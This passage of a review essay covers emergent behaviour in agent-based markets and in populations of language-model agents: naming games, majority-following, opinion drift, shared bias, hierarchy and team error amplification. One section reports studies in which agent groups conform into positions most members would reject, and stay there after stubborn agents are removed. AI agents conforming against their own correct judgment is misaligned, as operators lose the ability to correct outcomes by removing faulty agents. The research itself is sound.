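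Each trader has 100 rules, each pairing a condition with a forecast. For example, a rule might apply when the price has risen for three periods and is not too high relative to the dividend, and forecast that next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's. In the main experiments, the conditions used six facts about the price relative to the dividend and four about the price relative to its own recent averages. Rules that use the second group are a form of technical trading, which is forecasting prices from patterns in past prices. Traders act on the most accurate of the rules whose conditions hold.

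Occasionally, a genetic algorithm replaces each trader's worst rules with random mutations or combinations of old ones. New rules affect trading only if they prove accurate.

Arthur and colleagues compared two speeds of learning. In the slow version the genetic algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, and in the fast version every 250. They also changed two other learning settings, but got essentially the same results when they varied only the interval. They ran each version 25 times, with each run lasting 250,000 periods.

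When traders learned slowly, the price settled at the textbook equilibrium, where traders share the same correct expectations and nobody can profit from patterns in past prices. Most traders' forecasts were already close to correct, so their trading set a price that made any deviant forecasting rule inaccurate. Trading volume was low, and technical trading disappeared.

With fast learning, deviant rules appeared often enough to reinforce one another. If several traders happen to have rules that forecast another rise after the price goes up, their buying pushes up the price and makes the forecasts come true. Technical trading spread and persisted, with temporary bubbles and crashes. Trading volume was about three times as high as with slow learning, and volatile periods clustered together, as they do in the price of IBM shares. The market also kept evolving. When Arthur and colleagues removed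 successful traders, froze their rules and returned them to the market much later, those traders did worse than average.

The bubbles were small, however. The standard deviation of returns was 2.1007 with fast learning and 2.1002 with slow learning, and Arthur and colleagues had to magnify the price differences to make the bubbles visible. The main change in returns was that extreme ones became more common.

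In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi, Parker and Bedau used the Santa Fe market to study why traders would adopt rules that destabilise it. Each trader earned more by using technical rules, whatever the others did, but the traders together earned less when everyone used them than when nobody did. Traders who learn individually therefore end up worse off as a group.

A later correction casts doubt on the original result. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found that a faulty mutation step had systematically added conditions to the rules, which made technical trading appear to increase when the genetic algorithm ran more often. The corrected version partly supports the rival hypothesis that such traders always discover the textbook equilibrium. But according to a review of Ehrentreich's later book, *Agent-based modeling. The Santa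 Fe Institute artificial stock market model revisited*, the new mutation step generates so few technical rules that they never get established, which may give technical trading too little chance. Either way, the link between fast learning and bubbles depends on a programming detail that has no obvious counterpart in real markets.

### Traders who switch to what paid best

Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, replaced the thousands of evolving rules with a short menu of fixed ones. Traders choose from the menu according to recent profits. If *U*ₕ is the latest profit from rule *h*, minus any cost of using it, the fraction of traders who use that rule next is

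*n*ₕ = e^(β*U*ₕ) / (the sum of e^(β*U*ⱼ) over all rules *j*)

The number β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0, the traders ignore profits and divide equally among the rules. At very high β, nearly all of them use whichever rule has just earned the most. With two rules, the formula gives the same S-shaped curve as McCaul's voting rule.

Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, works through a market with two rules. Let *x* be the gap between the share price and its fundamental value. Fundamentalists forecast that the gap will close. Trend followers forecast that the next gap will be *k* times the last one they saw. The price equals the average forecast, discounted by the interest factor *R*, so if *n* is the fraction of trend followers,

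*x*(new) = (*nk*/*R*) × *x*(old)

Fundamentalists also pay a cost *C* for their research, while trend following is free. Hommes sets *k* = 1.2, *R* = 1.1 and *C* = 1. Near the fundamental value, both rules earn about the same before costs, so the cost determines the split, and *n* = 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The table shows what then happens to a small gap and to the long-run price.

| Intensity of choice β | Trend followers near fundamental value | A small gap is multiplied each period by | Long-run price |
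|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | Settles at fundamental value |
| 1 | 73% | 0.80 | Settles at fundamental value |
| 3 | 95% | 1.04 | Settles above or below fundamental value |
| 3.6 | 97% | 1.06 | Fluctuates chaotically |

A small gap starts to grow when trend followers exceed 11/12 of the market. This happens at β = ln 11 (about 2.40) by the formula, while Hommes gives 2.37. Just beyond this bifurcation, the price settles too high or too low. An overpriced share yields less than the safe asset, so fundamentalists, who bet against it, earn back part of their research costs. That keeps enough of them in the market to stop the gap from growing further.

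A second bifurcation follows at about β = 3.33. Traders now respond so strongly to small differences in profit that they overshoot. As the gap between the price and its fundamental value widens, fundamentalism becomes more profitable, traders switch to it, and the price moves back towards fundamental value. Near that value, the research no longer pays for itself, so traders return to trend following and the gap widens again. The price first moves in cycles, and at higher β it becomes chaotic. If Hommes adds a little noise, the price also switches between periods above and below its fundamental value.

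The example relies on a particular strength of trend following, *k*. If *k* is below 1.1, the fundamental value is always stable, and if *k* is above 1.21, the price may diverge to infinity.

The market can be unstable even without a research cost. In another example, fundamentalists compete with optimists, who always expect the price to be a fixed amount above its fundamental value, and pessimists, who expect it to be the same amount below. No group pays a cost, but the price still cycles when β is high. As β grows without limit, the market approaches a four-period cycle in which all three groups earn the same average profit. This undercuts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that irrational speculators lose money to rational ones until they disappear.

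The calculations show that a market can be unstable without outside shocks. In Hommes's two-rule example, the price can fluctuate forever even though the fundamental value never changes and no news arrives. A higher β destabilises the price, even though it makes traders more responsive to results and better at picking the most profitable rule.

### Many rules, the same statistics

Modellers usually defend such simulations by comparing them with stylised facts, the statistical regularities that real markets share, such as fat tails (extreme price changes are more frequent than a bell curve would predict) and the clustering of volatile periods. The main objection is that too many models pass this test. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) reports that a very large number of models with very different designs replicate these facts equally well. The Santa Fe market produces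 volatility clustering with 2,500 evolving rules, while *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) studies the same phenomenon with only two types of trader.

The problem also arises within a single model. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) notes that several combinations of parameters can generate the same statistics, so a researcher cannot safely attribute a change in the market to any one of them. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019) criticises many modellers for adjusting parameters by hand until the desired facts appear. The Santa Fe market shows the danger of relying on such matches, since its resemblance to IBM shares did not expose the faulty mutation step.

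One reply is that the models identify sufficient conditions for the stylised facts, as *Simulation of Stylized Facts in Agent-Based Computational Economic Market Models* (2018) puts it. This shows that bubbles do not require outside shocks, but not that strategy switching caused any particular bubble. Matching more of the facts at once is also a harder test, and *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility* (2019) reports that most existing models fail to reproduce the whole set.

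Other modellers fit their equations to historical prices. *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Stock Prices*, by Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan, estimates a model of strategy switching on annual US data. Lof found that adding speculators to a standard model greatly improved its match with US share prices, especially during the bubble of the 1990s. Fitting historical prices is better evidence for a model than reproducing a list of stylised facts, although a model with more types of trader can fit any history more easily.

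The most promising reply to this objection is to check the behaviour of individual traders as well as the price. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), which proposes simulating markets with neural trading bots, considers the objection the sharpest one against its own validation method. It argues that such checks reduce the problem without eliminating it, because fewer mechanisms can match detailed individual behaviour than can match market totals. These checks should be easier with AI agents than with human investors, because an experimenter can record every forecast and order and test directly whether language model traders switch strategies as Brock and Hommes assumed.

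## Experiments on how language model agents reach agreement

Experimenters have to infer how language model agents respond to one another from the choices they make, because a language model contains no readable list of rules like the one the traders follow in the Santa Fe market's program. Most of the controlled experiments use a simple task in which each agent picks one of a few options, learns what others picked, and picks again. Usually no option is better than the others, and no leader announces an answer. If all the agents end up with the same option, it is hard to tell whether they influenced one another or shared a preference from the start.

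### The naming game

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses the naming game, which earlier researchers ran with human volunteers. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picks a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt never mentions a population, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to seek general agreement. All the agents in a population run on the same model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

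At first, matches were rare and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter became dominant. Populations of three of the four models had agreed on a letter by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that chose from 26 letters. Positive feedback produced the agreement. In one set of trials with Llama 3.1, agents that had matched in their first encounter repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

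If the letters were equivalent, each should have won about equally often, but some won much more often than others. Sometimes this was because individual agents already preferred a letter. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did every population. But populations also favoured particular letters when individual agents had no measurable preference.

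To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time with an empty memory and 48.7% after one encounter, neither significantly different from half. After two encounters, the figure was 56.3%. When two agents first mismatch, each adopts the other's letter, so neither letter gains. The bias appears after a second mismatch. Agents that had failed with Q and then M chose M 55% of the time, while those that had failed in the opposite order chose it 85% of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, those two figures would add up to 100%. The slight lean towards M makes it more common, so agents match on it more often in later encounters, and it usually becomes the shared choice.

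The agents were unbiased when tested with an empty memory, but that test could not detect the bias each one already had in how it reacted to a confusing history.

Once every agent uses the same name, the population normally keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this agreement was by adding committed agents, which always used the other name. The whole population switched only when the share of committed agents passed a threshold, and otherwise it stayed mixed. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. With language models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. The threshold depended heavily on which name the committed agents were trying to replace. A name that rarely won when no name was established yet was also easier to overturn, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents.

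The two extremes come from different conditions. The 2% is one agent in a population of 48, in which each agent remembered three encounters. The other models played in populations of 24, remembered five encounters, and had to switch within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

### The majority force

Agents in the naming game learn about the population one partner at a time. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) describes an experiment in which each agent sees everyone's choice at once. Half the agents start with one arbitrary opinion and half with the other. The program then picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. The agents have no memory, receive no reward and are not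 told to agree.

Let *m* be the lead of the first option, meaning the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the group size *N*. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority. This is the same curve as McCaul's voting rule, but in his model large majorities overcorrect and cause cycles, whereas here a majority reinforces itself.

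Two values of β matter. The first is β = 1. The average opinion of agents that have just chosen is tanh(β*m*), which is close to β*m* when the lead is small. With β = 0.8, a lead of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.08 among these agents, so it fades away. With β = 1.5 it grows to about 0.15. Physicists know this phase transition from a simple model of magnets, in which atoms line up with their neighbours once the temperature is low enough. Above β = 1, the lead grows until it reaches a level *m*\* that reproduces itself:

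*m*\* = tanh(β*m*\*)

That level may still fall short of unanimity. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent that chooses again dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* contains about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls to one at the second important value,

β ≈ (ln *N*)/2

Above it, ordinary chance soon removes the last dissenter.

For 50 agents, the second value is about 1.96. If β is 1.5, the lead settles at about 0.86, so 46 or 47 agents hold one opinion and three or four hold the other. This is a dynamic equilibrium, since the majority is stable but the dissenters keep changing. The boundary is gradual in a group this small. By the same equations, the 50 agents would become unanimous by chance roughly once every ten rounds, where a round gives each agent one choice on average. A group of 1,000 with the same β would have about 70 dissenters and would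 practically never become unanimous.

In the preprint version, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), De Marzo and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 50 agents for each model, and each agent chose about ten times. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement every time. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did, and Llama 3 70B agents moved towards full agreement but did not reach it in time.

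For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the level required for full agreement rises. The *critical group size* is the size at which the two are equal. The table lists the sizes that *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports from the published paper, along with the majority force that the formula requires at each size.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force required |
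|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No limit found up to 1,000 | Above 3.5 at 1,000 |

De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and split any group that failed to agree into its two camps, which then faced a new choice. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

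The critical size rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The models did about equally well when asked only to count opinions on a list, so better counting does not seem to explain this increase. The trend is based on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024, and the fitted curve leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its critical size is unknown. De Marzo told Öz that every model followed the same law, but the preprint makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

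The comparison with people is weaker. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports a "Dunbar number" of up to about 1,000 for AI agents, against 150 to 200 for people. But Dunbar's number estimates how many relationships a person can maintain, and agents don't need relationships to agree on a letter after reading a list. A fair comparison would require giving people the same list and question.

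### Agents that exchange reasons

The agents in *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) also argue. El and colleagues ran more than 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents, for eight rounds each. Every community discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to accept or reject. For mathematics, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, so each had some expertise of its own. For politics, each received a profile of a person's background, political views and personality. In every round, agents sent their neighbours in a fixed network a short message with their position and one reason for it. The prompt grouped messages from friendly and unfriendly neighbours separately.

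To measure how firmly an agent held its opinion, El and colleagues asked for its vote five times and compared the answers. Most communities began nearly indifferent, and conviction rose in every setting as the agents talked. More communities reached consensus over time, and some divided into firm camps. The initial majority did not always win. In mathematics, groups with all four models switched from wrong answers to correct ones more often than the reverse. On political statements, groups with three of the four models moved to the right.

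El and colleagues fitted a rule that resembles De Marzo's but gives separate weights to friends and opponents. Let *s*ⱼ be +1 or −1 according to neighbour *j*'s current answer, and let *g*ᵢ be agent *i*'s own leaning on the question. The probability that agent *i* next answers +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)), where

*h* = *F* × (sum of *s*ⱼ over friendly neighbours) + *U* × (sum of *s*ⱼ over unfriendly neighbours) + *g*ᵢ

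A positive weight draws the agent towards its neighbours' answers, and a negative one drives it away. The fitted weights were as follows.

| Model | *F*, mathematics | *U*, mathematics | *F*, politics | *U*, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

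Only GPT-4o-mini agents on political questions clearly moved away from their opponents. In six of the eight cases, agents moved towards neighbours that the prompt called unfriendly, though less than towards friends. Two camps can rarely last under these conditions, because a stable split needs repulsion about as strong as attraction.

El and colleagues also found that neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. Among GPT-4o-mini agents, the weight of a friendly neighbour was 3.22 when it was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. They use this to explain why discussion improved accuracy. But eight rounds of discussion also give every agent eight more attempts, and El and colleagues note that models often do better with more computation. An agent that works out the answer by itself in a later round will appear to follow its correct neighbours. A comparison group that answered again in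 every round without reading messages would show how much of the gain comes from discussion.

El and colleagues' fitted rule predicts well. The scoring weights changes of opinion and non-changes equally, so a rule that assumes nobody ever changes their mind scores 50% on the next round. The fitted rule scored 75–86% on new questions. With GPT-4o-mini on three types of network that were absent from the fitting data, it scored 85–98% on the next round and 60–89% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial votes. A rule fitted to a mixed community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 80–82% on the next round, so the approach also works for larger groups and newer models.

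The outcome of an individual community remains hard to predict. When El and colleagues reran a community with the same agents, question and network, it often ended in a different kind of outcome. The rule was better at predicting the overall mix of outcomes, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics. It counts each message as a vote, without considering the reason given. Its accuracy without this information suggests that agents respond largely to which side their neighbours are on, although good arguments could account for some of the changes it misses.

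### Influence or shared bias

Agents can agree without influencing one another. If a model nearly always answers "yes", a thousand copies of it will be almost unanimous even if none of them sees the others' answers. De Marzo and colleagues ran into this problem when they named the two options "yes" and "no". Randomly swapping the labels could not cancel the strong preference for "yes", so they used the letters k and z instead. Their majority force therefore measures influence with most of the bias removed, and it can't be used to tell whether influence or bias matters more when both are present.

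De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, kept "yes" and "no" and measured both forces. The agents sit on a square grid, and each one sees the states of its four nearest neighbours before it answers which state it would like to have. If *k* is the number of neighbours at "yes" minus the number at "no", the fitted rule is

ln[*P*(yes)/*P*(no)] = 2(*h* + *Jk*)

Here *h* is the model's own bias and *J* is the influence of each neighbour. For Llama 3.1 8B, at the lowest setting for output randomness, *h* was about 2.8 and *J* about 0.35. By this formula, an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still answers "yes" 94% of the time. Bias was also stronger than neighbours' influence in the two other small open models De Nobili tested, and in one of them, Phi-4-mini, that influence was almost zero. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference".

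Llama 3.1 8B agents did respond to their neighbours in El and colleagues' experiment. A version of the rule that used only each agent's own leaning scored 50% or less for this model, and adding the weights for neighbours raised the score to around 80%. The scoring favours rules that predict changes, so it understates the effect of a fixed bias, but neighbours clearly mattered. The task is a likely reason for the difference from De Nobili's results. De Nobili's agents saw four one-word states and had no reason to care about them, while El and colleagues' agents read arguments about a question. De Nobili also found in preliminary tests that a different prompt can dramatically change the balance between the two forces. The balance therefore depends on both the model and the task, and developers would have to measure it for each system they build.

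Agents still show a shared bias when they discuss real subjects. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes 150 experiments that started with a large majority for or against bitcoin or veganism. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could turn against it. Opinions on veganism drifted towards approval. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared several mathematical models of opinion change and found that a drift by all agents towards a single opinion mattered most, ahead of loyalty to an initial opinion and a preference for like-minded neighbours. The strength of the drift depended on the language model and the topic.

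These studies infer the bias from the agents' behaviour. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) studies bias more directly, by adding a known bias that raises or lowers the odds that the model outputs a particular answer. The experimenters can then vary only that bias, and fit the model's original bias and the strength of interaction separately.

The best evidence that interaction itself can matter is that groups sometimes reach the opposite of what their members initially prefer. Flint and colleagues ran the naming game with pairs of socially loaded words. A single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents of four different models had nearly identical tendencies, yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on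 "his". Independent agents that followed their initial preferences could not produce these results.

Flint and colleagues nevertheless derived such outcomes from the behavior of single agents. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. They measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory, then used the resulting table to simulate populations without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched populations of real language model agents. This fits Bedau's idea of weak emergence. A safety test of a single agent could in principle predict the collective bias if it covered the agent's reactions to other agents as well as its first answer. Testing every possible memory is feasible when there are 1,365 of them, but not when agents remember long conversations.

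The simulations also show why size matters. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of populations that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Chance early on can lead a small population to agree on either word, but in a large population chance averages out and the slight bias in how agents react to their memories determines the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

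Larger groups thus became more predictable in Flint and colleagues' experiments but less able to agree in De Marzo and colleagues'. The two findings are compatible because the agents had different information. An agent in the naming game remembers at most five encounters, however large the population is. De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list that grows with the group, and most models follow the majority less reliably when the list is long. Agents with only local information can also fail to agree. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on either "less" or "more" because agreement on either word was unstable and the agents drifted away from it.

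De Nobili argues correctly that when bias dominates, agreement among many agents is no better evidence than one agent's answer. The further claim that agreement becomes informative once influence outweighs bias does not follow, because agents that copy one another can all repeat the first agent's mistake. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, influence was strong and bias nearly absent, yet the unanimous choice carried no information because the options were meaningless. Agreement is good evidence when the agents have partly independent information and respond to its quality, and neither *h* nor *J* measures whether they do.

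### What arbitrary choices leave out

Following the majority does no harm when two options are equally good, but it can lead agents into error when the majority is wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, who adapted Solomon Asch's conformity tests from the 1950s. Language models had to judge simple images, such as which of two lines matched a third in length, and were always right when they answered alone. When the prompt included a group's wrong answer, they began to give that answer too, and did so more often if the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". The invented group never changed its answer, so the experiment measures how one agent responds to pressure, not how a population reaches agreement.

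*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, studies populations of agents. According to Dolan, it covers nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. Groups of 50 agents often got stuck for a long time in positions that most of their members would have rejected alone, because a majority that formed early by chance had kept itself going. A few stubborn agents could also tip a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the experimenters removed them. A group's history can therefore matter as much as its current membership, so an operator who removes a faulty agent may not undo its effect.

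Two-option experiments also cannot record a compromise, a new proposal or a decision to stay undecided, so they may exaggerate how readily agents agree. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents allocating funds tended towards consensus, but kept more diverse views when they formed opinions freely than when they chose from a list. Letting agents talk while they still choose from fixed options seems to make less difference. When Flint and colleagues let naming-game agents give short justifications for their words, collective bias still appeared among neutral agents and grew with population size. They have not yet tested whether conversation can also reverse a preference.

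As Öz points out, useful teamwork would require agents to do much more than agree on an option. They would also have to divide the work, understand what others know and pursue a common goal, and none of the majority-following experiments tested these abilities. De Marzo expects that goals or rewards would make coordination easier. That is plausible when all the agents want the same thing, as in the naming game, where both partners gain from a match. It is much less plausible when agents have good reasons to disagree, such as a buyer and a seller, or two research agents with different evidence.

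## Roles, hierarchy and the measurement of emergence

Agents that have to agree on a letter succeed by becoming alike, but agents that write software or move a heavy object together often do better if one leads or each does a separate part. Such roles are harder to detect than agreement. Researchers can see a shared word directly in the message record, but they have to infer who influences whom, and agents can differ by chance without having roles.

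### Leadership among agents with a joint goal

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. A small neural network picked each agent's direction of movement based on the positions and velocities of all three agents and the locations of the obstacles and target. The agents learned by trial and error over 20,000 attempts. They earned rewards for pushing the box, bringing it closer to the target and getting it there, and lost points for collisions, but no reward depended on taking a particular role.

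To measure influence, Chen and colleagues calculated how much a small change in one agent's position or velocity would alter another agent's action. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the sensitivity of agent *i* to agent *j*. The net influence of agent *i* is

*D*ᵢ = the sum over all other agents *j* of (*s*ⱼᵢ − *s*ᵢⱼ)

An agent scores high if the others respond strongly to it and it responds little to them. Chen and colleagues call the highest scorer the leader.

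When the target was at the top left, agent 1, which started directly behind the box, led for the first 12 of 50 steps, while the box moved straight up. Agent 2, which started on the right, then led for 26 steps as the box passed between two obstacles and turned left. Agent 1 led again on the final stretch. When the target was at the top right, agent 3, on the left, led during the turn instead of agent 2.

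The agents did not start alike, since each had a different position relative to the box. The measure will also almost always find a hierarchy. Chen and colleagues count any difference in *D* as a hierarchy, and the three values always add up to zero, so a hierarchy is absent only if all three are exactly zero. Untrained networks would almost certainly show a hierarchy by this measure too. Comparing trained with untrained agents would show how much of the inequality comes from learning to work together.

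Chen and colleagues trained the agents on the same course six times, changing only the random starting values. Agent 1 led throughout in three of the runs, and the leader changed in the other three. Chance during training can therefore decide whether a team has a permanent leader, even when the task and the agents' positions stay the same.

### Rank that builds up over generations

In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) studied a population whose members can start out almost equal in ability. The agents are simple programs that gather food in groups of three, reproduce in villages and eventually die. Each has an ability α that stays fixed for life, and the first generation's abilities cluster around 100. In each group, one agent speaks and the other two listen. The chance of speaking follows the formula that Brock and Hommes used for traders choosing a rule, with ability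 in place of profit, and β again sets how much small differences matter. More able agents also get more of the food, and ability affects how many offspring agents have. A child's ability is 95% of its stronger parent's plus 5% of its weaker parent's, sometimes with a random mutation of typical size *u*.

To measure hierarchy, Mao and Tino counted how often each agent listened to each other agent. They then assigned every agent a level *h* so that speakers sit, as nearly as possible, one level above their listeners. The *trophic incoherence*, a measure that ecologists developed for food webs, is the average over all these listening events of

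(*h* of the speaker − *h* of the listener − 1)²

The result is 0 if B always listens to A, 0.75 if B does three-quarters of the listening, and 1 if they listen to each other equally often. Mao and Tino required a median below 0.45, with little variation between runs, to call a hierarchy stable. For a pair of agents, 0.45 would mean that one agent does about 87% of the listening.

Each combination of settings ran 20 times for 30,000 steps. When *u* was 0.1 or less, incoherence stayed above 0.9 however much the first generation differed in ability. When *u* was about 0.5, some runs produced a hierarchy and others did not. Hierarchies formed reliably when *u* was 1 or 2. The size of mutations therefore mattered much more than the initial differences, which mainly affected how quickly order appeared.

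The inheritance rule explains much of this result. Parents with abilities of 100 and 102 have a child with 101.9, so initial differences soon shrink unless mutations create new ones. The speaking rule then turns small differences in ability into large differences in the chance of speaking. If β is 1, an agent with a one-point advantage is 2.7 times as likely to speak as its rival, and one with a ten-point advantage is about 22,000 times as likely. Rank follows from ability almost by design, so the model is useful mainly for showing when differences in ability last. By analogy, copies of one language model might need a continuing source of variety, such as separate memories or tools, to keep distinct ranks.

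### The shape of the network

Both experiments let the pattern of influence develop. Other researchers fix who can interact with whom and measure how the group's behaviour changes. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà placed 40 agents on three kinds of network: small-world, where most links are local and a few are long-range; scale-free, where a few hubs have many links; and random, where agents are linked at random.

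The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours for 50 rounds. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent adjusted its tendency to cooperate by imitating higher-scoring neighbours, by learning from its own payoffs, and by taking advice from a language model. At round 30, the experimenters forced 15% of the agents to defect.

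Cooperation peaked at 80% and recovered from the shock within eight rounds. Small-world networks had the most cooperation and the most equal payoffs, with a Gini coefficient of 0.236, compared with 0.420 for scale-free networks (0 means perfect equality). Part of that gap arises because an agent's payoff is the total from all its games, so agents with more neighbours can earn more. Even if everyone cooperates, a hub with twelve neighbours earns 36 points per round and an agent with three earns 9. Dividing each agent's payoff by its number of games would show whether hubs also earn more per game.

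In the long run, the population settled into low cooperation if its average initial tendency to cooperate was below about 0.35, and high cooperation if it was above. It could no longer recover once the share of agents forced to defect passed a threshold somewhere between 15% and 30%, and repeated shocks did more damage than a single large one.

The agents' ability to recover came from the imitation and learning formulas that de Curtò and de Zarzà wrote into them, not from the language model. Without these formulas, agents levelled off at 55% cooperation and did not respond to the shock. Adding the language model's advice raised cooperation by ten percentage points over the best version that used only the network's structure.

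### How errors spread in teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how team structure affects practical work, including web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them or taking a vote. In a decentralised team, agents debate with one another. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and reviews the results. A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents talk directly to one another.

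The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the agents' activity logs. They do not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. The table lists them beside the average success rates and the failure rates calculated from those averages.

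| Structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate, relative to a single agent | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues themselves put the relative failure rate at about 1.1 to 1.3, still far below 17. The log-based measure is also hard to interpret, because they report no coordination failures among independent agents, which have nothing to coordinate. When they accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success. But this test is weak because they gave each structure one amplification value for all six sets of tasks, so it can't cleanly separate the spread of errors from the structure's other features, such as its cost.

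Counts of actual mistakes give better evidence that checking helps. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in the three kinds of team whose agents check one another's work, and rose by 4.6% in independent teams. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions. Answers left out necessary earlier information in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator, compared with 24.1% with independent agents. Catching errors is a different benefit from the one in McCaul's model, where layers stabilise a population by weakening the signals that pass through them.

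The benefit of using a team depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, and centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In Minecraft planning, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps, while a team split the work into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, then used up its budget on messages. Across all tasks, the average gain from using a team was about zero.

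### Information that only the group carries

A team can outperform one agent simply because it makes more attempts. To test whether a team is more than a collection of individuals, some researchers look for *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone.

Suppose two agents each send a job to server A or server B, choosing at random. A server overloads if it gets both jobs.

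| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A | B | No |
| B | A | No |
| B | B | Yes |

An observer who sees only agent 1's choice or only agent 2's has a 50% chance of correctly predicting whether an overload will occur, while one who sees both can always predict it. Each choice alone therefore provides 0 bits of information about the overload, and the two together provide 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

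Most cases are mixed. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend dividing the total into four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

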